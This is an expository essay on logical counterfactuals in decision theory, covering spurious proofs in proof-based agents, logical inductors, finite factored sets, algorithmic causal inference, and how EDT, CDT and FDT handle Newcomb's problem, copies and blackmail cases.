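Fallenstein pointed out in the same thread that some spurious implications remain provable. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10 and breaks ties in favour of the $10. Arithmetic proves that taking the $10 yields $10, and no outcome is better, so it also proves that the agent will take the $10. It therefore proves that the agent won't take the $5, and so proves "If I take the $5, I get $10". This implication is spurious but harmless, because the agent takes the $10 anyway. Slepnev accepted the correction.

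We can show that such proofs never mislead this agent. A spurious implication might make an action look better or worse than it is.

If a provable implication makes an action look better, the agent might take that action. But arithmetic proves only truths, so once the agent has taken the action, the predicted outcome must occur. The agent therefore can't be misled into an action by a false prediction of its outcome. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* relies on the same point.

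The agent judges each action by the best outcome it can prove, so it ignores a spurious implication that makes an action look worse. For example, it can prove that taking the $10 bill yields $10, so a spurious proof that taking it yields nothing has no effect. The agent therefore does at least as well as it would by taking any action whose real outcome is provable.

The argument is sound, but it relies on a distinction between honest and spurious implications that the agent has no way to make. *We* know that the larger bill is worth $10 because we can read the world's program and imagine different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who does this has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent that is part of the world has to make that division itself.

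Slepnev admitted in 2011 that he couldn't say exactly what makes a counterfactual "silly" rather than "serious". One reader suggested that an implication might be silly if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by tweaking the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. So although his rule picks the right action in many cases, it doesn't define what it means for an outcome to depend on an action.

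### What if π were 3?

Demski also objected to calling the relation in Slepnev's post "logical causality". To him, that name suggests an ability to answer questions such as "What if π = 3?", but Slepnev's method handles only questions about the agent's own actions.

Slepnev's method works when arithmetic can't rule out the actions that the agent is considering. But with the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, arithmetic can easily rule out a wrong product, and it then proves every implication that begins with that product, much as the standard theory of counterfactuals makes every counterpossible true. So provable implication gives no useful answer in the case that made people want a causal arrow from mathematics to the world.

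The method has the same trouble with agents other than the one using it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that can return High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but whose code just returns Low. High would be best for it. But one can prove in arithmetic that the program returns neither High nor Med, so returning either one provably implies a payoff of 3, and the method may recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether such a program is an agent at all, any more than a rock with "Low" written on it. That is a fair question, but a causal graph would still show that High has a higher payoff than Med.

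The agent must be able to prove outcomes even for its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein note that it may not find the proofs it needs if the world is random, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

Better proofs can even leave an agent worse off. In a game from Slepnev, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she will do this and writes 1, because anything higher would leave it with nothing. An agent that couldn't predict her might have done better, since she would have had less reason to write 9.

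### Dividing by zero

One might hope to avoid these problems by using probabilities instead of proofs. The agent would then ask how likely each outcome is given that it takes a certain action, as EDT does. The usual formula is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, both probabilities on the right are zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. The proof-based approach had a different problem, because an action that the agent had ruled out provably implied every outcome.

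A logically omniscient agent that knew its own program would still have this problem, because it would know the program's output and give every other output a probability of zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of updateless decision theory that maximised expected utility would face the same problem whenever it considered an output that the agent doesn't return.

The obvious repair is to say that no agent can be completely certain of its own actions, since its hardware might fail. The formula then has a value, but it may be the wrong one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Suppose that turning left is worth 5 and turning right is worth 10, but a damaged agent will go on to lose 100. The agent's expected payoffs are about:

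Left: 5

Right: 10 − 100 = −90

So it turns left every time, which is why a right turn would be evidence of damage, even though turning right doesn't damage anything. This has the same structure as the chewing-gum case, with the cosmic ray in place of the gene. The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent shouldn't infer an option's worth from having chosen it.

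An agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment, so Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that the agent does something else whenever it is too sure of its next action. This resembles Nesov's rule, with confidence in place of proof. They think their rule solves many cases but not all. Suppose an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the agent steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee it, and the agent will learn that stealing is profitable. But if it then starts to steal routinely, nobody will hire it.

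Random experiments also cause trouble when an agent has a copy. In the comments on his 2012 post, Slepnev considers an agent and its copy that both occasionally act at random. If they randomize independently, an experiment shows the agent what happens when its own action changes and the copy's doesn't, which leads back to something like CDT. If they always randomize together, the programmer has in effect told the agent where its copy is, which the method was supposed to let the agent discover by itself.

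### Later work

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a proposal to leave the agent's source code out of the axioms it uses in its proofs. This blocks the argument for taking the $5, because the agent can no longer prove from arithmetic what it would do if it found a certain proof. A commenter objects that this puts back a barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world. The proposal also seems to give up the method's main attraction, since an agent that can't use its own code in a proof can't prove that its twin has the same code.

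A 2023 post, *Threatening to do the impossible*, looks for a solution within proof theory rather than having the agent choose at random. It accepts that the worse option is logically impossible for the agent but argues that the agent can still reason about it.

Löb's theorem causes trouble beyond decision theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form sentences about their own knowledge. For example, many of these logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. It then follows, by reasoning like Löb's, that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this result. Such a logic might block the proof that leads the agent to the $5, but it wouldn't by itself remove spurious implications, since they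 come from the meaning of →.

Löb's theorem has been more useful for predicting what programs will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for programs with limited time and memory, so the results no longer require a halting oracle.

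*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a bounded version of the theorem to a program that cooperates if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, both will find any short enough proof that they cooperate, and then cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists if the programs can search far enough, so they do cooperate. The reasoning is as self-fulfilling as it was for the agent that took $5, but here the result is good. It also avoids spurious implications, because neither program has to evaluate what would follow if it did something else.

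## Can patterns of independence show which logical facts cause others?

Another drawback of substituting provable implication for causation is that implication often runs both ways. If a whole number is even, so is its square, and vice versa. Pearl's rules don't work on graphs with loops, and a graph with an arrow for every implication would have a loop between these two facts. It would also have one between every pair of theorems, since any theorem provably implies any other.

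We could try to break the loops by drawing arrows only from axioms to what we derive from them, but the direction of an arrow would then depend on which axioms we chose, and mathematicians can often swap an axiom for one of its consequences. For example, Euclid assumed his parallel postulate, while many modern textbooks assume instead that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on the line. Given Euclid's other axioms, each of these follows from the other, so the arrow between them would point away from whichever one the textbook assumed.

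Some implications that do matter to an agent also look nothing like causes. *operationalizing fdt* describes someone who finds a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: either she will die soon or she will set fire to $10. Given this proof, burning the money implies that she won't die soon, but it would be odd to say that burning it saves her. (The post doubts that anyone could really end up with such a proof.)

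One could avoid all this by drawing arrows only from logical facts to machines. That is enough when two machines run the same computation, but not when a predictor proves what the agent will do, because the search for a proof and the agent's decision function are different computations. An FDT agent will take both boxes if no arrow runs from her output to the result of the search, or if the arrow runs the other way.

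People do have intuitions about these arrows. One example in the post is that a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). It seems natural to say that there are two such cases partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but strange to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two such cases. A definition of logical causality should explain that difference.

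### Two digits and a program

The post proposes to define the arrows by conditional independence, using the same rules for screening off as an ordinary causal graph. The author guesses that these rules are closely connected to why people have a concept of causation, and are therefore enough to define logical causality too.

To see how independence can give an arrow a direction, let A be the billionth binary digit of π and B the billionth binary digit of the square root of 2. A program works out both digits and returns C, which is 1 if A and B are both 1, and otherwise 0. A reasoner who hasn't calculated anything gives each of the four combinations of A and B a probability of 1/4. Her probability for A then depends on what else she learns:

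| What she learns | Probability that A = 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| B = 1 | 1/2 |
| C = 0 | 1/3 |
| C = 0 and B = 1 | 0 |

Learning B doesn't change her probability for A. Learning that C is 0 rules out the combination where A and B are both 1, and A is 1 in only one of the remaining three. If she then learns that B is 1, A must be 0. So A and B, which were independent, become dependent once she knows C.

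This is how two separate causes of one effect behave. A flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, the battery becomes the likely cause. If C were instead a common cause of A and B, or a step on the way from one to the other, A and B would be correlated at first and become independent once C was known. The probabilities therefore suggest arrows from A and B to C, which match the order in which the program works.

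They don't quite prove it. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can reproduce any probabilities, including these if its numbers cancel out exactly and leave A and B independent. Researchers usually reject such graphs by a rule called faithfulness, which says to prefer graphs whose arrows explain all the independences we observe (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008, *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*). The usual defence is that if nature picked the strength of each causal connection at random, an exact cancellation would have probability zero.

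That defence is weaker for logical facts, because nobody picks the strength of a logical connection at random. Suppose the program instead returns 1 when A and B differ. Any two of A, B and C are now independent of each other, and together they determine the third. The program still computes C from A and B, but the probabilities are the same whichever of the three we call the effect.

### How to forget a fact

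The method also works only if the reasoner doesn't already know the answers. Once she has worked out that A is 1, she gives that a probability of 1 whatever else she learns. A is then independent of everything, and her graph has no arrows to or from it. A researcher studying sprinklers would have the same problem if she had only ever seen a sprinkler running, but she could wait for a day when it was off. The billionth digit of π never changes, so according to the post, the reasoner needs some way to "forget" it.

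She could use the probabilities she had before she did the calculation, either by returning to a record of her earlier beliefs or by erasing the arguments that led her to the answer. The post calls such methods "janky", and it is hard to know how much to erase. If she forgets that 678 × 987 is 669186 but remembers the three partial products, she can add them up to get the answer again. If she also forgets how to multiply, she loses her reason for thinking that the two calculators will agree. She needs to forget the fact while remembering how it relates to other facts, but the post doesn't propose a specific way to do this.

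Another option is to take the probabilities from a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the sentence a 50% probability that day. Roughly, the market is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

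Suppose two programs compute the same function by different methods, and the market keeps pricing the claim that the first returns 1 differently from the claim that the second returns 1. A trader who has noticed that the programs always agree can buy the cheaper share, sell the more expensive one, and profit every time. A logical inductor therefore has to learn that the outputs match, and it can do so before anyone has computed them. *Logical Induction* (2016), a fuller account, compares the logical inductor to Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal but uncomputable method for predicting empirical facts, rather than to a practical algorithm.

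To find out which logical facts cause others, we would look at the prices on a day before the market had settled on an answer, but those are the prices we have least reason to trust. The definition of a logical inductor only forbids *unlimited* profits, so its prices can be foolish for any finite number of days at the start, provided that it loses only a limited amount. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) recalls that inferring logical causality from such prices was one of the first ideas he and his colleagues considered after discovering logical induction. He now thinks that using Pearl's methods to do this was "doomed to fail", because too many of the variables were deterministic functions of one another.

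The post's remaining option, which doesn't require ignorance, counts two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs have something in common, so that having one proof helps us write the other. For example, proving by long multiplication that 678 × 987 = 669186 takes four lines, one for each partial product and one for the total. Proving that 678 × 986 = 668508 also takes four lines, but given the first result, it takes only one, subtracting 678. Together the proofs take five lines instead of eight, so they overlap by three. Because people are often confident of things they can't prove, the post suggests extending this from proofs to heuristic arguments, which make a conclusion likely without proving it.

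A commenter on the post points out that this measure can't detect negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, because having a proof of one thing never makes it harder to prove another. The measure also seems to fail on the pattern used to decide which way the arrows point. Suppose it takes 10 lines to prove that A is 1 and an unrelated 20 lines to prove that B is 1. Proving "A and B are both 1" takes 31 lines, and this proof overlaps with each of the others. If we assume that A and B are both 1, we can prove either half in one line, and having proved A doesn't help us prove B. So A and B don't overlap before or after we assume the third fact. If the third fact were their common effect, assuming it should have created an overlap, and if it were their common cause, they should have overlapped from the start. The author says that graphs made this way would need checking against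 intuition, and at least for proofs, they seem to fail that check.

### When different arrows fit the same numbers

Even with suitable probabilities, we may not be able to tell which way an arrow points. Consider an agent who hasn't yet decided what to do in Newcomb's problem. She is 60% sure that her function will return "one box", and she knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever it returns. Her probabilities are:

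| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
|---|---|---|
| **Function returns "one box"** | 0.594 | 0.006 |
| **Function returns "both"** | 0.004 | 0.396 |

We can produce this table with an arrow from her output to the prediction, using the numbers 0.6 and 0.99, or with an arrow from the prediction to her output. In the second case, the predictor expects one box with probability 0.598, and the agent takes one box with probability 0.993 if the predictor expects it and 0.015 if not. Graphs that imply the same independences, like these two, are called Markov equivalent, and no amount of evidence about independence can tell us which is correct.

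The agent's money depends on which graph she uses. If the arrow runs from her output to the prediction, she takes one box, as before. If it runs the other way, setting her output cuts the arrow, so the probability that the box is full stays at 0.598. She then expects $598,000 from one box and $599,000 from both, so she takes both. This is the old disagreement between FDT and CDT, and it can't be resolved from the table.

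*operationalizing fdt* acknowledges this problem but replies that real causal graphs contain many variables, so we can usually find another one that shows which way the arrow points. This works here if we add a variable for whether the predictor has made a mistake. The chance of a mistake is 1% whatever the agent's function returns, so the mistake is independent of the function's output. But it isn't independent of the prediction, because the chance that the predictor expects one box is 60% if the predictor is right and 40% if the predictor is wrong. The output and the mistake therefore behave like the two digits, and the prediction behaves like the program that combines them, so both arrows should point to the prediction.

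The reply is fragile, though. An agent could easily have no idea what she will do, and so be exactly 50% sure that she will take one box. The predictor would then be equally likely to expect either choice, whether or not she had made a mistake. The mistake would therefore be independent of the prediction as well as of the output, and the same argument would work in reverse.

Janzing and Schölkopf choose between Markov equivalent graphs differently. They think the separate mechanisms in a correct graph should have nothing in common that needs explaining. Suppose a switch moves a bell-shaped distribution of measurements to the left or right, so that the combined results have two humps. This is easy to explain if the switch affects the measurements. If the measurements affected the switch, it would have to respond to them along a curve precisely matched to the position and width of the humps.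 Even a slight change to that curve would destroy the two bell shapes, so the match would be a suspicious coincidence.

The same reasoning favours an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction. That graph needs two unrelated numbers, her 60% and the predictor's 99%. The reversed graph needs 0.598, 0.993 and 0.015, and changing one of these alone would make the predictor more accurate about one choice than the other. But this test also fails when the agent's probability is 50%, because both graphs then need exactly the same numbers.

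These difficulties matter less if the rules of conditional independence are the only part of causation worth caring about, which is the post's position. Many people who work on causation would disagree. For them, an arrow is also a claim about what an intervention would do, and two graphs that fit the same observations can imply different results for the same intervention. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) gives this view a formal basis. It defines three logical languages, one for ordinary probabilities, one for interventions and one for counterfactuals, and each can express strictly more than the one before. Some claims about interventions therefore can't be translated into claims about independence.

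A defender could reply that these extra claims matter for rain because we can test them, whereas nobody can intervene on a digit of π. In mathematics, there may be no fact beyond the pattern of independence that could make an arrow right or wrong. This position is consistent but hard to combine with functional decision theory. Under the theory's logical do-operator, an arrow is a claim about what would follow if the agent's function returned something else, and Markov equivalent graphs imply different claims of this kind.

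In the post's own recipe, the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against her probabilities, and revises it if the two don't fit. The author admits that a proper formalisation wouldn't need the guess. When two graphs fit equally well, the agent keeps whichever one she guessed, and no later step would reveal a wrong guess.

### Order without chosen variables

All these methods start with a list of variables, and we had to think of adding the predictor's mistake ourselves. Garrabrant objects that Pearl's approach depends heavily on this choice of variables and that this dependence goes unacknowledged. He starts instead with only a set of possibilities and considers every variable we could define on it. Many of these variables are functions of one another, which is what made Pearl's methods unsuitable, so he replaces causal graphs with what he calls finite factored sets.

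Factoring a set of possibilities means finding variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility, as a row and a column pick out one square on a chessboard. There are 4 ways to factor a set of four possibilities and 1,681 ways to factor a set of eight. If the number of possibilities is prime, the only way is with a single factor that distinguishes them all.

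A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors from which we can work out its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. Garrabrant proves that two variables' histories have no factors in common exactly when the variables are independent for every way of assigning probabilities to the separate factors. We can therefore use independence to learn about variables' histories, and so about their order.

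His first example has two bits and a variable for whether they are equal, which is what we need for Newcomb's problem. Let the first bit be the agent's output, the second the prediction, and the third variable whether they match. Suppose the output is independent of whether they match, and not just because the probabilities happen to work out that way.

1. Because the output and the match are independent, their histories have no factors in common.
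2. We can work out the output from the prediction and the match, so every factor in the output's history is in the history of at least one of those two.
3. None of them is in the history of the match, so they are all in the history of the prediction.
4. By the same reasoning, the match's history also lies within the prediction's.
5. The match can go either way, so its history contains at least one factor, and the output's history doesn't contain that factor. The output's history is therefore only part of the prediction's.

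So the output comes before the prediction. The argument holds for any number of hidden factors, and we didn't have to assume a direction for any arrow.

The framework also helps explain why some suppositions are clearer than others. We can suppose that the agent's output is different by changing the factor behind it and keeping the match fixed. If she was going to take both boxes and the predictor expected this, she now takes one box and the predictor expects that instead, as FDT requires. But to suppose that the *prediction* is different, we have to decide whether to change the output or the match. Someone who supposes that 678 × 987 is 669168 must likewise decide which line of the working to change. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value determines every factor in its history, which in this model is true of the output but not of the prediction.

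This result supports FDT less than it seems to, because "before" here only means that one history contains another. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain yesterday, and her brain state at that time determines what she does today. Her act today still comes "before" yesterday's prediction, because everything that determines the act also went into the prediction. So the result doesn't show whether her output affects the prediction or some earlier state affects both. The desk calculator raised a similar problem because it screened off the other two calculators without causing what they showed.

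Garrabrant suggests that we can also read the order as showing which concepts are more basic. For example, a symbol might be 0 or 1, and independently blue or green. We could also describe it as bleen or not bleen, where "bleen" means "blue and 0, or green and 1", but number and colour come before bleen in the order. This reading seems to suit logical facts better, since they don't happen at any time.

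Finite factored sets might also remove some loops. An agent's expectations about the effects of a decision influence what she decides, and the decision then produces the effects, so a graph with a single node for "the effects" would contain a loop. Garrabrant suggests treating her expectations as a rough version of how things will turn out, which can come before the decision, with the full version after it.

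Garrabrant doesn't claim to have a theory of logical causality, though. In 2021 he thought his approach was much closer to one than Pearl's but "still far from ready". A major obstacle arises with four equally likely possibilities, such as the four combinations of the two digits. They can be divided into equal halves in three ways. Any two of these divisions are independent, and together they determine the third, so by the argument above each would have to come before the others. No factored set can represent this. Garrabrant expects something close to this pattern to appear many times in the prices of a logical inductor. It was also unknown whether any procedure could always determine if a given order follows from a given list of independences.

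### Two people who write down π

Janzing and Schölkopf want to find causes without using probabilities at all. If two essays are very similar, we suspect copying, although we have only one pair of essays and no statistics. To make this precise, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. The information that two strings x and y have in common is

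I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

or the number of symbols we save by describing them together. If they have a lot in common, then one influenced the other or something else influenced both. The algorithmic Markov condition extends this to whole graphs. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object has no further information in common with anything except its own effects.

In their example, two people are each told to write down 1,000 binary digits, and both write the same string, beginning 11001001. The string is the start of π in binary, so they may both have thought of π without communicating. A short program can print it, so K, the length of its shortest description, is small, and the two copies have little information in common even though every digit matches. If the string had come from coin tosses, its shortest description would be about 1,000 digits long, and the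 copies would have about 1,000 digits of information in common, which would suggest that the two people had communicated.

If we apply this to the two calculators, we no longer need the logical node. The number 669186 takes 20 binary digits to write, but given a description of either machine and its keystrokes, a short program can simulate the machine and print the result. Given the machines' initial states, the screens share no further information, so the ordinary graph, with a factory and two machines, already satisfies the algorithmic Markov condition. The factory and the people who pressed the keys can explain why both machines multiply and why they have the same inputs.

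Janzing and Schölkopf's test shows that we don't need a physical link between the two people to explain why their digits match. This doesn't rule out a mathematical cause. Both people may have chosen π by coincidence, but once they had, all 1,000 digits had to match as long as neither made a mistake. Someone who draws a causal arrow from π to both sheets of paper can accept the test's result, since she never thought a physical link was needed. But she can no longer cite the long match as proof of her arrow, because by this measure there is almost nothing left for it to explain.

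Her best reply is that Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but ignores how long it takes to run. By that measure, a result that takes a century to compute contains no more information than the program that computes it, as it would for a logically omniscient reasoner. If we count only programs that finish quickly, the result may look random to anyone who can't run the computation that long, and two copies of it will share a lot of information, which makes the logical node useful again. Measuring the overlap between proofs has a similar effect, because a step-by-step proof of what a calculation returns gets longer as the calculation does.

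Janzing and Schölkopf have their own reasons to consider other measures, since no program can compute K for every string. They also give an example in which limits on computing hide a cause. An encrypted message depends on the original text, but with a good cipher, no efficient test can detect that dependence without the key.

Whether two outputs need a shared cause may therefore depend on what the person asking already knows or can quickly work out. Janzing and Schölkopf accept something like this for ordinary causes. Two strangers have very similar genomes because both are human, so only similarities beyond those all humans share suggest that they are related.

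## Can we reason about copies and predictors without logical causes?

An agent facing a copy of herself has to choose even if nobody has worked out which logical facts cause which, and she may not need to know. Several theories let her cooperate with the copy, or take one box in Newcomb's problem, without assuming that mathematical facts cause physical events. Some philosophers argue that she should instead defect against the copy and take both boxes.

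### Correlation without direction

The simplest substitute for logical causation is evidential decision theory (EDT). An EDT agent is unsure what her decision function returns until she has decided, just as someone who hasn't multiplied 678 by 987 is unsure of the product. She gives a probability to each combination of her own choice and her twin's, then works out how much she should expect to get given each choice. Her calculation is the same whether her output causes her twin's, her twin's causes hers, or something else explains both.

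She can also do without a rule for when two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose the other player's choice will match hers with probability *m*, whatever she does. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin dilemma, she expects:

Cooperate: 2*m*

Defect: *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*

So she cooperates if *m* is more than 0.75. The same rule applies to an exact copy, a faulty copy and a stranger who thinks a lot like her. She doesn't have to answer MacAskill's question about whether two calculators "really" run the same algorithm, but she still needs a way to estimate *m*.

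EDT also avoids having to decide what to keep fixed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives the example of someone who guesses heads when a coin lands tails. If she had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But if we keep fixed the fact that her guess was wrong, the coin would have landed heads, which is silly. For coins, we can use a causal model to decide which fact to keep fixed. For logical facts, the post argues that the best we have is a logical inductor's probabilities, which don't favour either choice. An EDT agent keeps neither fact fixed and considers only how likely tails is, given her guess.

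Some correlations lead evidential decision theory (EDT) to recommend bad choices. In Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma*, an honest and excellent predictor writes to the owner of a building that either she will pay him $1,000 or the building already has termites, which will cost $1,000,000, but not both. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the building has no termites. Knowing her own mind perfectly wouldn't help her, although noticing a craving might help someone deciding whether to chew gum.

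Suppose 1% of buildings have termites, regardless of whether their owners would pay, and the predictor sends the letter whenever it would be true. An owner who would pay gets the letter only if her building is sound, so she loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, or $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only if her building has termites, and she loses $10,000 on average.

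CDT and FDT owners refuse to pay. So does an updateless EDT owner, because she compares the two policies as if she hadn't yet read the letter. The termite case therefore gives us no reason to prefer logical arrows to updateless EDT.

### A proof in place of a letter

The woman who has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, is in a similar position, though she receives no letter. *operationalizing fdt* calls her case "logical XOR blackmail", where XOR means "one or the other but not both". Her proof implies that she will live if she burns the money and die soon if she doesn't, so EDT recommends burning it.

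Whether FDT gives the same answer depends on the arrows. Suppose some long calculation determines both the outcome of her deliberation and whether a hidden illness will kill her. The calculation then has the same role as the gene in the chewing-gum case, and there is no arrow from burning the money to surviving. If she sets her output directly and cuts the arrows into it, her chance of dying stays the same, so she keeps the $10. If she forgets what is downstream of her output but leaves the incoming arrows in place, she burns it. Both forgetting operators led to the conclusion that a rescued traveller should pay her driver, but they give different answers here.

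Updatelessness is harder to use here than in the termite case. An agent who refuses to update on observations can ignore a letter, but a proof isn't an observation. To ignore a proof, she would have to choose as she would have when she knew less logic. It is unclear how much less, and if she goes back far enough, she may no longer be sure that 2 + 2 = 4.

Logical arrows don't always remove this problem. Suppose a predictor promises an agent $1,000,000 if a certain digit of π is even, provided she would have paid him $1,000 had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and he asks for the $1,000. Before she knew the digit, a policy of paying was worth $499,500 on average. But her choice doesn't affect the digit, so she still treats it as odd when she applies the logical do-operator. She pays only if she adds a separate rule for ignoring some of the logical facts she knows.

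A defender of EDT can also question whether the case with the $10 could arise. The post says it is hard to imagine how anyone who never updated on observations could prove such a thing unless burning the money really was logically upstream of dying. If there is no other way to get the proof, the two theories agree. But someone might still want a theory to explain why burning the money would be a mistake if the case did arise.

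EDT has another problem, which FDT shares. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin while a woman sleeps. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. Each time, he offers her a bet on tails. Under one popular rule, she should think tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings. If she follows EDT, she also reasons that after tails she will make the same choice on both wakings, so she counts those winnings twice. She will then accept odds of up to 4 to 1. If the bet wins her $1 on tails and loses her $3 on heads, she will take it and lose an average of 50 cents per experiment.

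She can avoid this by never updating on observations. But she still has to learn from logical arguments, so she must treat a product she works out in her head differently from one she reads off a calculator. *operationalizing fdt* calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly", and Drescher had already doubted that anyone could draw it. CDT generally doesn't count a choice twice, because it credits each waking only with what that waking causes.

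### Perhaps she is the simulation

A CDT agent can sometimes take one box without any logical arrows. Suppose the predictor makes his prediction by running a faithful simulation of her. The simulation might behave differently if it could tell it was a simulation, so it must not be able to tell, which means she can't tell either. Suppose she assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box physically causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she isn't, taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000.

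Expected gain from one-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Expected gain from two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000 = $500

One-boxing is better if the probability that she is the simulation is more than about 0.1%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a similar argument in 2005. The argument requires only ordinary causes and an agent who doesn't know whether she is the simulation.

It also requires the simulated agent to care about the real one's money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, objected in 2021 that she might not. If she cares only about herself and the predictor will switch her off as soon as she has chosen, she gains nothing by filling someone else's box. That removes the $500,000 from the calculation but leaves the $500, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor also might not need a simulation, in which case the agent has no reason to wonder whether she is one.

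Carlsmith's main case against CDT involves two selfish, deterministic copies in identical rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for herself. It doesn't help a copy to wonder which one she is, because either way, taking the $1,000 makes her $1,000 richer than sending the million. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will send the money, CDT gives these figures:

Send: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

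Take: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

But she can't benefit from a 1% chance that her copy chooses differently. If she sends the money, so does her copy, and she gets $1,000,000. If she takes the $1,000, so does her copy, and she gets only $1,000. Carlsmith imagines offering her ten million dollars to write something on her whiteboard that her copy doesn't write, but she fails however hard she tries.

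A causal decision theorist can answer that the figures are for comparing what each act would add to whatever the copy has done, not for forecasting the outcome. But that comparison holds the copy's choice fixed while changing the agent's own, which the agent knows can't happen. One reader of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a post attacking FDT, found Carlsmith's twins case convincing support for the narrower claim that something is wrong with CDT.

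Making the copies unselfish doesn't always help. In *operationalizing fdt*, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a button. If at least two press, they win $1,000, but each press costs $1. All three want the same total to be as high as possible. A CDT agent considers what her own press would add:

| Other copies that press | Effect of her pressing |
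|---|---|
| Neither | loses $1 |
| Exactly one | gains $999 |
| Both | loses $1 |

The middle row would justify pressing, but the other two are identical, so she knows they will both press or both refrain. So she doesn't press, and neither do the others. All three get nothing, when they could have had $997.

A commenter points out that she could do better by choosing at random. If each copy independently presses about 99.95% of the time, there is a 0.1% chance that exactly one of the other two presses, so her own press is worth $1 in expectation and costs $1. She then has no reason to change her policy. But she would also have no reason to change if nobody ever pressed, and she is deterministic by stipulation.

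### Different graphs and different things to hold fixed

Another way to keep CDT is to change the causal graph. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. His graphs include the state that causes the agent's act, including her beliefs, desires and intentions. If the predictor responds to the same state, an agent who evaluates her intention, and not just her hand movement, can count the prediction as one of the intention's effects.

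Every arrow in this account can represent physical causation, but the account has the same limitation that Salamon's agent faced when she set her own circuitry. An intention is a state of one person's brain, so the graph still has no arrow from the intention to a copy that has never interacted with that person. Some of Spohn's readers go further and draw an arrow directly from the act to the prediction. Others object that this treats an earlier event as the effect of a later one.

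In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment changes what the agent holds fixed. He begins with a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain that the world is deterministic can raise her arm or keep it down. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she keeps it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
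| **Raises her arm** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Keeps it down** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She can't affect the past or the laws, and raising her arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so the usual version of CDT recommends raising it. But if she raises it, P is false, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true, and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should keep it down, and Kment agrees.

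His rule is to hold fixed the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If those facts determine what she will do, her act is evidence about them, and the rule gives the same answer as EDT. If they leave her act open, the rule gives the same answer as CDT. When she isn't sure which, she takes a weighted average of the two.

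This seems to give the right answer for Carlsmith's twins. The agent can't causally influence the code, the inputs or the copy's choice, and together these determine her act. When she considers sending the million, she assumes that this is compatible with those facts, so the copy must be sending it too. She cooperates without having to imagine a function returning something it doesn't return. But this approach has to give up a familiar dominance principle, on which one act is better than another if it does better whatever the unaffected facts are. Levinstein and Soares also reject dominance reasoning of this kind, and offer a case in which they think the best act is causally dominated.

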